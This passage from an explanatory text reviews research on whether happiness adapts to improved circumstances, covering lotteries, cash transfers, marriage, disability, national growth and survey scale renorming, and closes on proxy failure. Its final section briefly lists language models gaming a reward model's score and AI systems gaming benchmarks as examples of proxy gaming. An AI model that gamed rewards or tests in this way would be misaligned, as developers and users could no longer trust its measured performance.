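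## Whether people stay happier after their circumstances improve

The evolutionary models suggest why the pleasure of an improvement might fade, but we need data on real people to know how often it does. Here the goal is lasting happiness, and the proxy is an improvement in circumstances, such as a higher income or marriage.

Researchers can't observe happiness directly, so they usually ask about one of two things. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Emotional well-being is how people feel from day to day, which researchers measure by asking about yesterday's feelings or sending questions to people's phones at random moments. A change in circumstances can affect one without affecting the other. People may also change how they use the scale, which makes their answers harder to compare over time.

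### Lottery winners

The usual evidence for the treadmill is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 Illinois state lottery winners, who had won between $50,000 and $1 million, and 22 people from the same areas who had not won. They also interviewed 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents within the past year. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 5, and rated their pleasure in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

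| Group | Happiness before, as remembered | Happiness now | Happiness expected in a couple of years | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Comparison group | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The winners averaged 4.00 and the comparison group 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The accident victims, at 2.96, were clearly less happy than the comparison group. The researchers pointed out only that the victims' average was above the middle of the scale, though the study is often retold as if they had recovered completely. The winners did take less pleasure in everyday things, as one would expect if a big win makes them seem dull by comparison.

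The study can't show that people returned to a baseline, because the researchers interviewed each person only once and relied on memory for the "before" ratings. Nostalgia may have raised the accident victims' "before" rating of 4.41.

The lottery study was also far too small to detect a modest effect. On a 0–10 scale of life satisfaction, one standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another, is typically about 2 points. With 22 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations four times out of five takes nearly 1,600 people per group. We therefore can't tell from 44 interviews whether the winners were modestly happier than their neighbours or no happier at all.

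*Money and Mental Wellbeing* (Gardner and Oswald, 2007) uses records from before and after lottery wins. Two years after winning a medium-sized prize, British players had improved by 1.4 points on a 36-point measure of mental distress.

The Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* describes a much larger study, which the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published in 2020. In the autumn of 2016 they surveyed 3,334 people who had taken part in two Swedish lotteries between 1994 and 2011. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor, about $230,000 at the 2011 exchange rate.

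These players also answered only once, but chance had decided which of them won a large prize. Those who won little or nothing therefore show roughly how the large winners would have felt without the money. The Illinois comparison group, by contrast, came from the phone book and may not have played the lottery. The Swedish wins were spread over many years, so the researchers could check whether the effect of older wins had worn off.

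People who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives ten years later. They were much more content with their finances, but no more content with their health or relationships. They also rated themselves slightly happier, though not by a statistically significant amount. Lindqvist suggests that people base their answers about happiness on how they feel at the moment, and their answers about satisfaction on what they think they can demand of life.

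Most winners still had a significant part of the money after ten years, so their circumstances had stayed better. If half the gap between circumstances and reference point closed each year, as in the minimal model with a = 0.5, only about 3 per cent of the felt gain would remain after five years. The lasting satisfaction rules out complete adaptation at that speed, but not very slow adaptation, since at a = 0.1 more than a third of the felt gain would remain after ten years.

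### A thousand dollars a month

From November 2020 to October 2023, two American non-profits gave 1,000 people 1,000 dollars a month, with no conditions, and gave another 2,000 people 50 dollars a month for comparison. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random. The research organisation OpenResearch studied the results. Participants were between 21 and 40 and lived in Texas or Illinois, in households with an average income of about 29,900 dollars, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent.

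Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, measured life satisfaction, satisfaction with areas such as living standards and free time, and the balance of good and bad feelings. All of these were higher in the first year among people who received the larger payment. In the second year the differences were smaller and no longer significant, and by the end they were slightly negative but still not significant. Vivalt and colleagues point out that they might have drawn a different conclusion from only one year of data.

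*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for stress and mental distress. Recipients' stress was almost 0.1 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's in the first year and not significantly different in the second. By the third year, the best estimate was that recipients were slightly more stressed, and even a very small improvement could be ruled out. Over the three years together, the data ruled out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations. The trial was large enough to detect a fairly small effect, so this is much stronger evidence than a failure to find one.

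Vivalt and colleagues call the result consistent with the hedonic treadmill, but the recipients' circumstances may also have worsened again. In the first year they had much less trouble affording food than the comparison group, and this advantage also disappeared. Getting used to a higher income would not by itself make food harder to afford. Miller and colleagues suggest that recipients struggled to keep up with rents and debt payments they had taken on, or came under pressure to share the money with relatives. They may also have worried about the cash payments ending, although that explains the third year better than the second.

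Recipients and others in their households also worked less. For every dollar of the transfer, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents, so each $1,000 left it about $720 better off. That is still a large gain for a household with an income of $29,900 a year, so lower earnings can't explain the whole fade. The pandemic might explain some of it, because the first year of payments coincided with the worst disruption, when spare cash may have been unusually comforting.

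The American and Swedish results differ but don't necessarily conflict. The American payments totaled $36,000 over three years, and the large Swedish prizes were at least six times that. Most of the Swedish winners kept much of their money, while the Americans spent nearly all of theirs and ended with no higher net worth. As a hypothetical example, if a $230,000 prize raised satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations and the effect were proportional to the money, $36,000 would raise it by about 0.03, which the trial could not have distinguished from zero. The American recipients also knew that the payments would stop, so their initial elation could have faded without any change in their reference points.

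The effects of cash seem to last longer in poorer countries. McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2022) combined 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries. An average of two years after the transfers began, recipients' well-being and mental health were still better by about 0.1 standard deviations. This effect is small, the same size as the American effect on stress in the first year, but in very poor households the money may keep preventing hunger or illness, which people may find harder to get used to than an old car.

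### Marriage, bereavement, unemployment and disability

Germany has surveyed the same households every year since 1984, which lets researchers compare people's answers with their own earlier ones. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark and colleagues, 2008) used twenty years of this survey to follow people through six events: marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child, being laid off, and unemployment. *Hedonic capital, adaptation and resilience* (Graham and Oswald, 2010) notes that for five of the six, Clark and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis of complete adaptation. The exception was unemployment, to which men in particular showed little sign of adapting.

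When researchers "cannot reject" complete adaptation, any remaining effect is too small for them to distinguish from zero. Women's satisfaction two years after losing a husband was statistically indistinguishable from its level before the loss. Yet an earlier study of the same survey, by Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), found that widows and widowers took several years longer than that to recover on average. Few people lose a spouse in any one year of a survey, so researchers could easily miss a moderate, lasting drop in satisfaction.

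Marriage is the standard example of adapting to something good. Life satisfaction rises as the wedding approaches, peaks around it, and on average returns to its earlier level within a few years. Individual responses vary, however. Lucas and colleagues found that people who reacted most strongly to marriage tended to remain above their starting point years later, while others ended up below theirs.

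People can still benefit from a change even if their satisfaction returns to where it started. Yap, Anusic and Lucas (2012) compared British people who married with similar people who stayed single. The single people became less satisfied over time, while the married people held roughly steady. Suppose two people both start at 7. One marries, rises to 7.5 and returns to 7, while the other stays single and drifts down to 6.7. If the married person would otherwise have declined in the same way, marriage left them 0.3 points more satisfied, even though they are back where they began. Any claim of adaptation that compares people only with their own past could miss such a benefit. The true benefit of marriage could be smaller than this comparison suggests, because couples who marry may differ from people who stay single in ways that the matching missed.

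Unemployment has a longer-lasting effect. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Lucas and colleagues found that people who lost their jobs did not, on average, fully regain their former satisfaction, even after finding new ones.

The effect of disability is larger still. Lucas (2007) followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 British people for somewhat shorter periods. Satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the sample and the severity of the disability, and recovered little afterwards. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) used British data and estimated a larger recovery, of about half the loss after a moderate disability and about 30 per cent after a severe one.

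Illness seems to do less damage to people's moods. Graham and Oswald describe a 2005 study by Riis and colleagues, who repeatedly asked kidney patients on dialysis how they felt at that moment. The patients were no less happy than healthy people. Like Brickman and colleagues' study, this one compared different groups, so it can't show whether anyone's mood had fallen and recovered.

Graham and Oswald report that Di Tella and colleagues (2007) used the German survey to track 8,000 people from 1984 to 2000 and compare how income and social status affected happiness. In the year of the change, a rise of one standard deviation in status raised happiness about as much as a rise of half a standard deviation in income. Over four years, the same rise in status had as much effect as a rise of more than three standard deviations in income. The effect of status lasted, but the effect of income faded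 so much that the researchers could not reject the possibility that people had adapted to it completely. If status means standing above other people, the comparison model predicts this result.

### A set point that can move

Findings like these led psychologists to revise the idea that everyone returns to neutral. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), Diener, Lucas and Scollon proposed five changes. The level people return to is usually above neutral, since most people say they are happy most of the time. It differs from person to person, partly because of inherited temperament. One person can have several levels, because pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move separately. These levels can also change, and people differ in how fully they adapt to the same event.

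Psychologists call the level of satisfaction to which a person tends to return the set point. Fujita and Diener's 2005 analysis of 3,608 Germans over seventeen years provided evidence that this level can change. About a quarter of the participants had significantly different satisfaction at the end than at the start, and for 9 per cent the change was large. The set point therefore holds reasonably well for most people, but not for a sizeable minority.

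These revisions made the theory more accurate but harder to refute. It can explain a widow's recovery as a return to her set point, and her failure to recover as a change in her set point. To predict anything with it, researchers have to specify in advance which events change the set point.

Graham and Oswald suppose that each person has a stock of "hedonic capital", meaning psychological resources such as friendships, health, self-esteem and meaningful work. The stock wears away gradually and needs constant renewal. If someone loses a fifth of it each year and adds 20 units, it settles at 100. If a bereavement then removes 40 units at once and the yearly additions stay the same, the stock goes from 60 to 68, then to about 74 and 80, and eventually back to 100. Recovery would be quicker in the full model, where people put more effort into rebuilding after a loss. If unemployment instead cuts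 the yearly addition from 20 units to 15, the stock sinks towards 75 and stays there for as long as the unemployment lasts.

In this account, the widow recovers because new friends and activities have restored part of what she lost, not because her reference point has moved. A return to baseline on a survey therefore doesn't show that someone has merely got used to a change. The model explains why one-off losses and continuing ones have different effects, but it can explain a lasting drop in happiness among people who have found new jobs only if losing the old job did some further, permanent damage.

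Luhmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective Well-Being and Adaptation to Life Events*, combined 188 publications covering more than 65,000 people. They found that most events affected life satisfaction more strongly and consistently than feelings. The Swedish winners fit this pattern, and the dialysis patients seem to as well, though the evidence for them is weaker. How fully people adapt therefore depends on which kind of happiness is the goal. Adaptation is probably more complete for daily mood than for how people judge their lives.

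### Do people get happier as their country gets richer?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole did not become happier between 1946 and 1970, even though average incomes rose a great deal. This pattern is called the Easterlin paradox. Here average income is the proxy and average happiness is the goal.

Easterlin and O'Connor (2022), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, explain both halves of the paradox by comparison with others. At any one time, people with high incomes are happier because others have less, but when all incomes rise, so does the standard of comparison. If happiness depended only on a person's income divided by the average, someone earning $60,000 in a country where the average is $50,000 would be just as happy after both figures doubled. If people got completely used to their incomes, that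 could also explain why average happiness stays flat, but it would explain less well why richer people are happier at any one time. People who have been rich for decades should be used to it, yet they are happier than people who have been poor for decades.

In their 2008 paper *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox. Using data from more countries, they found that happiness tended to rise with national income over time. They argued that Easterlin's failure to find a significant relationship was weak evidence that none exists. Japan had been one of the best examples of the paradox, with satisfaction staying flat through decades of rapid growth. Stevenson and Wolfers showed that the wording of the Japanese survey had changed several times, and that satisfaction rose with income during the periods when the wording stayed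 the same.

Easterlin replied that they had mistaken the business cycle for a trend. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so income and happiness rise and fall together even if happiness ends each cycle where it began. Detecting a trend takes at least ten years of data, and preferably more, to be sure of covering a full cycle. Many surveys in countries leaving communism began after the collapse and recorded only the recovery, so Easterlin and O'Connor analysed 13 such countries separately.

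*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defends the claim again with data on up to 123 countries. In these data, Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while life satisfaction fell, and life satisfaction in India stagnated despite rapid growth. The long-run relationship between growth and happiness was weaker among 71 less developed countries than among developed ones, and statistically insignificant in both groups. According to O'Connor, even the largest estimate implies that an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point.

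The gain would take a century mostly because one extra per cent a year accumulates slowly. After a hundred years, income would be about 2.7 times what it would otherwise have been. *The Easterlin paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2024) compared individuals in over 150 countries and found that an income 2.7 times higher went with 0.4 points more happiness on a 0–10 scale, other things being equal. O'Connor's largest estimate is more than twice that. The comparison is rough because the surveys and scales differ, but an effect of this size would be far from trivial. The case for the paradox has to rest on the other estimates being smaller and on none of them being clearly different from zero. Each country supplies only one long-run trend, so even 123 countries make a small sample, which could fail to reveal a real effect.

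The result also seems fragile. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* repeated Easterlin's analysis with small changes. The paradox largely disappeared when the analysts classed one more country as leaving communism, and also when they used data up to 2020 instead of 2019.

In a new version of their paper, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) separate rich countries from poor ones. Among low-income countries, those with higher incomes are happier, and countries become happier as their incomes rise, whether or not the analysis controls for social conditions such as health and social support. In rich countries, income has no significant effect once the analysis controls for those conditions, and the results for middle-income countries are mixed. But higher income can improve health, so holding health constant leaves out one way growth could make people happier.

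O'Connor would object that yearly data mix short-term cycles with long-term trends. The 2024 version of the paper covered 2009 to 2019, a period that began in a global recession and was mostly recovery. The poor-country result is therefore less certain than it looks, though it agrees with the cash-transfer studies, which often chose recipients at random. Prati and Senik (2026) question the paradox on other grounds in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* They argue that Americans' well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s if one corrects for changes in how people use the scale.

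Even a completely flat trend in happiness would not prove that people had adapted. O'Connor lists other possible causes, including pollution, congestion and declining trust. According to one theory, growth produces such harms and people then spend more to protect themselves, which raises national income further. Income, the proxy, would then rise partly because of damage to well-being, the goal, even if nobody had adapted.

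### High incomes and daily feelings

Researchers also disagree about whether more money stops improving people's daily feelings once they earn enough. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional well-being levelled off at an income of around 75,000 dollars a year, although their evaluation of their lives kept rising. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had sent questions to people's phones at random moments, found that happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, so going from 100,000 dollars to 200,000 made as much difference as going from 50,000 to 100,000.

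Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, and reported in 2023 that both had been partly right. Among roughly the least happy fifth of people, happiness rose with income up to about 100,000 dollars and then levelled off. Among happier people it kept rising beyond that income, and among the happiest it rose faster. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions about the previous day, to which most people gave the happy answer. Researchers can use such questions to identify miserable people, but not to tell how happy everyone else is.

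Despite the agreement, *Income and emotional well-being* (2024) found that emotional well-being plateaus at an income of around 200,000 dollars a year for both unhappy and happy people.

These studies compared people on different incomes, many of whom had presumably been on them for years, and didn't follow anyone through a pay rise. People used to 150,000 dollars still reported feeling better than people used to 50,000, which is evidence against complete adaptation. But cheerful people may find it easier to earn more, and the better paid may just enjoy earning more than others. So we can't tell from these data how long the employee will enjoy her extra 300 euros a month.

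### Where adaptation is complete, partial or absent

The table grades each kind of change by how far people adapt to it on average.

| Change | Adaptation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Nearly complete within a few years | Similar people who stay single may become less satisfied |
| Widowhood | Nearly complete, but possibly slow | A moderate lasting loss could escape notice |
| Three years of monthly payments, United States | Complete by the second year, and small lasting benefits for mental health are ruled out | Circumstances may have slipped back too |
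| Large lottery prize, Sweden | Little for life satisfaction | The gain in day-to-day happiness was too small to confirm |
| Cash transfers in poorer countries | At most partial after two years | Few studies follow people for much longer |
| Unemployment | Little for men, and incomplete even after a new job | Lasting damage to health or earnings may explain part of it |
| Severe disability | Partial at best | Estimates of the recovery range from hardly any to about 30 per cent |
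| National economic growth | Unresolved | Too few long-run trends, and results that change with the method |

Only the American trial comes close to showing that a benefit disappeared. Researchers did not detect a lasting effect for widowhood, for income in the German survey, or for the Swedish winners' day-to-day happiness, but their data are consistent with a modest effect in each case.

The minimal model treats gains and losses alike, but the most lasting effects in these studies come mostly from losses. This suggests that someone who wants lasting happiness would gain more by avoiding long unemployment or a preventable disability than from another pay rise. Income remains a usable proxy for well-being among poor people, and it may remain a usable proxy for life satisfaction at much higher incomes, although each additional euro adds less.

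## Whether feelings adapt or people use the answer scale differently

Suppose a woman who takes up weight training rates her strength at 3 out of 5 before she starts. A month later, heavy bags feel light and she answers 5. After a year she lifts far more than she did in that first month, but she no longer notices how light the bags feel, and she answers 3 again. The weights she lifts show a lasting gain in strength, but someone who saw only her answers might conclude that training can't produce one.

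If people whose lives have improved give the same answers on happiness surveys as before, their pleasure may have worn off. Or they may feel better but rate their happiness more strictly, so that a 7 out of 10 now stands for a happier life. This stricter rating is an example of scale renorming, a change in what people mean by a given answer, whether or not their feelings have changed. Researchers have no fixed standard to check the answers against, and much of the evidence for adaptation consists of such answers. In terms of Goodhart's Law, well-being is the goal and the number people give is the proxy.

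The comparison with strength is limited because it is much less clear that the woman could be wrong about how happy she feels than about how strong she is. But renorming can happen without any such mistake. She may know exactly how she feels and still rate that feeling lower once she believes life can be better than she used to think.

### Two explanations for one answer

Suppose researchers could measure well-being on a fixed scale, and a man who scores 5 on it answers 7 in a survey. He then finds a better job and a better flat, and a few years later he answers 7 again.

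| Explanation | True well-being before | True well-being after | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adaptation | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Scale renorming | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Under renorming, he used to rate a life worth 5 as a 7, and now he gives a 7 only to a life worth 7. Researchers see only the last two columns, which are the same in both rows. Interviewing more people wouldn't help, because their answers would also fit both explanations.

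Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, compares rating one's life to marking schoolwork. A strict teacher and a generous one can agree on how good an essay is and still give it different marks. Renorming is like the same teacher becoming stricter over time. One possible cause is the limited room at the top of the scale. Someone who is already at 8 and expects life to keep improving would soon reach the top, so she may keep answering 8 but use it to mean a better life each year.

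Prati and Senik express the difference in two formulas. With x for circumstances and b for the reference point, they amount to

adaptation: answer = report(feeling(x, b))

renorming: answer = report(feeling(x), b)

The reference point changes the feeling itself in the first formula, but only the number a person chooses to describe the feeling in the second. In the minimal model with x at 80 and b at 65, one person might feel a gain of 15 and report it, while another feels the full 80 but reports only how far it exceeds the 65 she now thinks of as normal. Both answer 15, and their answers will match in every later period as well.

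Prati and Senik also distinguish two ways a scale can move. If h is true well-being, then

answer = (h − k) / d,

where k is how far the bottom of the scale has shifted and d is how much the whole scale has stretched. A shift of 2 turns an 8 into a 6, while a stretch of 10 per cent turns it into about 7.3. Both processes can also happen together with adaptation, so the truth could lie anywhere between the two rows of the table.

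### Rating something that stays the same

One way to detect a change in how people use the scale is to have them rate something that hasn't changed. With anchoring vignettes, people rate the lives of imaginary people as well as their own. Suppose Anna and Ben both rate their own lives at 7, but Anna gives an imaginary life an 8 and Ben gives the same life a 6. Ben seems to rate more strictly, so he is probably more satisfied than Anna. Researchers could compare one person's ratings in different years in the same way. But respondents may fill in missing details from their own situation, or sympathise more or less with the imaginary person, and then they are no longer rating the same thing.

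Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, added calibration questions that gave people nothing to sympathise with, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. They used 3,358 online workers' answers to 18 calibration questions, some of them vignettes, to estimate how high each person's numbers generally were and how widely they were spread. People who gave high numbers on the calibration questions tended to give high numbers for their own well-being too. Correcting for scale use and random error removed more than half of the apparent variation in well-being between people, but hardly changed the relationship between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age or income.

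The correction also made people's ratings of their own height agree better with their height in physical units, which suggests that it captures real differences in how people use the scale. When many of the same people answered again, typically seven weeks later, only about 55 per cent of the variation in how high they scored things persisted. Kaiser (2026) points out in *Comments on Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity* that comparing people with their own earlier answers therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. Random changes in how strictly people rate would mostly cancel out in a large survey, but estimates of adaptation would be distorted if an event such as a pay rise tended to make people stricter. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but leave it to later research.

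Circles may be the wrong tool for that research. Someone who has discovered how good life can be has no reason to rate a circle as any lighter. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use are common to all kinds of question, so a correction based on circles would miss the rest. The renorming that could explain the treadmill may well be in the part it misses, because it concerns people's idea of a good life. Vignettes about life satisfaction might detect it, but they are also the vignettes most open to the objection that readers imagine different lives from the same description.

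### Rating the past again

New Zealand admits some migrants from Tonga by lottery. Fabian describes a study by Stillman and colleagues (2015), who asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ladder from the poorest people to the rich. The migrants' real incomes had risen, but they placed themselves no higher than the people who had lost the lottery. Yet they rated their old lives in Tonga 0.75 steps lower than their present ones. Because the ladder measured wealth, the answers could be roughly checked against income, and the migrants' ratings of their present position did not reflect a real gain. They were now living among richer people, which probably changed what they meant by *rich*.

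Prati and Senik apply the same idea to half a century of American surveys. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average, on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. By 1964, the average had risen to 6.81. But when people in 1964 were asked where they had stood five years earlier, their average answer was only 5.92. If they remembered correctly, they were giving a 5.92 to the same lives that Americans had rated 6.58 in 1959.

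Memory may be biased, so Prati and Senik asked a sample of Americans to rate their lives and then, two weeks later, to rate them as they had been at the time of the first survey. The second ratings were 0.12 points lower. Adding 0.12 to the remembered 1959 rating of 5.92 gives 6.04. Subtracting that from the 1964 rating of 6.81 gives a corrected improvement of 0.77 points, more than three times the rise in the ratings people gave at the time.

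Repeating this step up to 2008 implies that Americans' well-being roughly doubled if the scale only shifted, and rose to about 2.5 times its original level if the scale only stretched. The second figure equals 17.2 on a ladder with steps the size of those in 1959. Taken literally, either result would put the average American in 2008 well above the best life that people in 1959 thought possible. Prati and Senik say that one should probably not conclude that happiness more than doubled, because their calculation assumes no adaptation. They think it equally extreme to conclude that happiness stayed flat because people's answers did.

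The correction of 0.12 makes little difference to this result, which depends more on the assumption that people underrate the past by the same amount whether it was two weeks or five years ago. To check this, Prati and Senik tested how well people in Britain remembered their income, and found the same average error after one year as after two. Well-being also still rose when they corrected for a bias five times as large.

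Easterlin's explanation, which Prati and Senik report, is harder to rule out. He suggested that people asked about their past happiness recall what they had and judge it by what they want now. A family that was content in a small house in 1959 might rate that year low in 1964, after getting used to a larger one. The two-week test would hardly detect this error because little changes in that time, but the error could be large after five years of rising incomes. The income test can't detect it either, because people can recall their income without judging how they felt about it.

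Fabian ran two surveys, of about 280 and 1,050 people, designed to make errors of memory an unconvincing explanation for the results. Renorming, in which people change what the points on the scale mean to them, was widespread in both. The results suggest that people can say their lives are getting better while giving the same number every year. Prati and Senik asked Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in five years. It had risen for 42 per cent, fallen for 20 per cent and stayed the same for 38 per cent. These answers make it likely that renorming happens, but they don't establish how much of a flat trend it explains.

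Re-rating can also reveal losses that current ratings miss. Ukrainians' average answer was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But in 2023 they rated their lives of five years earlier much higher than their current ones, and Prati and Senik estimate that true well-being had fallen by almost two points on the original scale. Ukrainians probably had not got so used to the war that they felt as well as before, so renorming is more plausible here than in the American data. Other explanations are possible, such as large differences between regions.

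Renorming, instead of nostalgia, could explain why the accident victims in the 1978 lottery study rated their past so highly. Once they had experienced paralysis, they may have judged that the ordinary life they had lost deserved a higher rating.

Prati and Senik also checked their corrected measure against behaviour. In German data from the 1980s, a rise in the corrected measure predicted marriage and childbirth in the following year better than a rise in the ordinary answers did, though it was no better at predicting the end of unemployment. Hindsight can't explain this, because people gave their answers before the weddings and births. But the corrected measure could predict better only because it contains less noise. It compares two answers from the same interview, while the ordinary measure compares answers given a year apart, each affected by the mood of the day.

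### What dissatisfied people do

Behaviour is also the best evidence that satisfaction ratings mean anything. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for decades. The less satisfied people were with their job, home, partner or health in one year, the more likely they were to quit the job, move house, separate or go to hospital in the next. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single rating predicted these events better than other facts such as income, education and marital status combined.

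In principle, such data could reveal renorming. If workers now rate their jobs more strictly, someone who gives a 5 out of 10 today is more satisfied than someone who gave a 5 thirty years ago, and should be less likely to quit. Kaiser and Oswald pooled the years, so their analysis doesn't test this. Even a proper test would be hard to interpret, because people quit partly because they find a better job. If all jobs improve together, workers could enjoy their jobs more than their parents did and still quit just as often, so quitting would measure relative satisfaction, as the ratings would.

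### Whether the steps are equal

Suppose everyone in one group answers 6, and in another, half answer 4 and half answer 9. The second group has the higher average, 6.5. But if each step above 6 stands for a third as much well-being as each step below it, a 9 is worth 7, and the second group's average falls to 5.5. Which group ranks higher depends on how much well-being each step is assumed to represent.

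The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang turned this into a general objection in 2019. A scale of answers may be only ordinal, meaning that a 7 is better than a 6 but nobody knows by how much. If so, they argued, almost any finding about happiness can be reversed by giving the answers different numbers while keeping them in the same order. An exception is a comparison in which one group has at least as large a share of people as the other above every point on the scale. For example, if everyone in one group answered 6, and half of another group answered 6 and half answered 9, no such renumbering could give the second group a lower average.

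Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, examined how much this matters in practice. For the paper's 2026 version, they asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to space the numbers along a line to match the gaps they had in mind when answering. On an index where 0 means equal gaps and 1 means a single gap takes up the whole scale, the average was 0.17, after they excluded careless answers and corrected for people who had not moved the numbers far enough. Kaiser and Lepinteur regard this as mild, though a scale on which half the steps are three times the size of the others would score about the same. The relabelling in the two-group example is slightly less uneven than that.

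They then reanalysed 73 economics papers on well-being, containing more than 28,000 estimates. About 60 per cent of the results can change direction if any relabelling is allowed, and about 25 per cent if only plausible relabellings are allowed. Of the most precise findings, those with less than a one-in-a-thousand probability of arising by chance, about 95 per cent remained statistically significant under every relabelling. Bond and Lang's objection is therefore mathematically correct, but it doesn't make happiness research as a whole unreliable.

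The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable. Estimates of how much income would make up for being unemployed varied substantially, even under plausible relabellings. This is a problem for claims of partial adaptation, such as the estimate that people recover about half of their lost satisfaction after a moderate disability. Suppose someone's reported satisfaction falls from 8 to 4 and then rises to 6. She has recovered half her loss if all steps on the scale are equal, but three quarters of it if the steps above 6 are a third of the size of the others.

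Kaiser and Oswald's results are somewhat reassuring. The chance of leaving a job or a home fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose, as one would expect if the steps on the answer scale were roughly equal, assuming the urge to leave is proportional to dissatisfaction.

Equal steps wouldn't rule out renorming. In earlier experiments that Prati and Senik describe, people tended to divide whatever range they had in mind into equal parts. For instance, when asked to match words from *young* to *old* with ages, they split the human lifespan into equal intervals. If people treat possible lives in the same way, the steps will be equal in any given year but will grow as the range of possible lives widens. In *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) studied people's answers through long interviews and concluded that researchers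 should not take the scales at face value.

### Progress that surveys miss

If renorming is large, part of the apparent treadmill is real progress that the surveys miss. The goal, well-being, rises while the proxy, the survey answer, stays the same. This is the reverse of Goodhart's law as seen in Hanoi, where the tail count rose without a matching fall in the number of living rats. The cause also differs, since nobody in the American surveys was trying to raise the average answer.

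In practice, a government could abandon a policy that works. According to Prati and Senik, 85 per cent of the OECD countries with a national well-being framework use life satisfaction in it. A country that improved housing for everyone might see no lasting change in the answers and conclude that the money was wasted. It could also overlook a disaster if people responded by expecting less. Prati and Senik recommend that surveys also ask people each year how satisfied they were a year ago, and at least once how satisfied they were two weeks ago, to estimate memory bias. These questions cost little to add, though the answers wouldn't show whether people judge the past by how they felt or by what they had.

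Renorming would undermine some findings about adaptation but not others. If the Swedish lottery winners became stricter in their ratings after they won, the money did them more good than their answers indicate. Randomised trials can have the same problem, because a payment could make recipients stricter than the comparison group. In the American trial of monthly payments, though, renorming would not explain why recipients also lost their advantage in affording food.

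## What happens when the measure is revised after every round

People whose lives improve may start rating them more strictly without noticing, whereas institutions often raise their standards on purpose. When nearly every candidate passes a test, the examiners raise the pass mark or write a new test, and candidates then learn to meet the new standard. A proxy treadmill is a cycle in which agents game a proxy, somebody raises or replaces it, and the gaming starts again. The biologists Dakota McCoy and David Haig introduced the idea in 2020 to explain a contest between mothers and embryos. Similar contests take place over university grades, academic papers and the scores of AI systems.

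### What pushes a proxy away from its goal

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) made the treadmill part of a general theory of proxy failure in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They use "proxy failure" to mean any divergence between a proxy and its goal, even a partial one. In their theory, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. Neither regulators nor agents need conscious intentions, so an embryo can be an agent and its mother's body a regulator.

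| Case | Regulator | Agents | Goal | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi's bounty | Colonial government | Residents | Fewer rats | Rat tails |
| Early pregnancy | Mother's body | Embryos | Healthy offspring | Hormone level |
| Recruitment | Employers | Students and their universities | Able recruits | Grades |
| Theory conference | Programme committee | Researchers | Good papers by people who understand them | Written submissions |
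| Training on a reward model | Developers | Language model | Good answers | Reward model's score |
| AI benchmarks | Researchers and customers | AI companies | Capable systems | Test scores |

John and colleagues argue that regulators can rarely do without a proxy, because they can't observe most goals directly or foresee every consequence of agents' actions, and they need a single scale to rank their options.

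A proxy comes under pressure to fail when it has consequences for the agents and they can raise it in ways that don't serve the goal equally well. Hanoi's bounty on rat tails rewarded people for breeding rats but not for blocking drains, which might have reduced the number of rats without producing any tails. John and colleagues expect such loopholes to be more common in complex systems, which offer more ways to raise the proxy, but they acknowledge that this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

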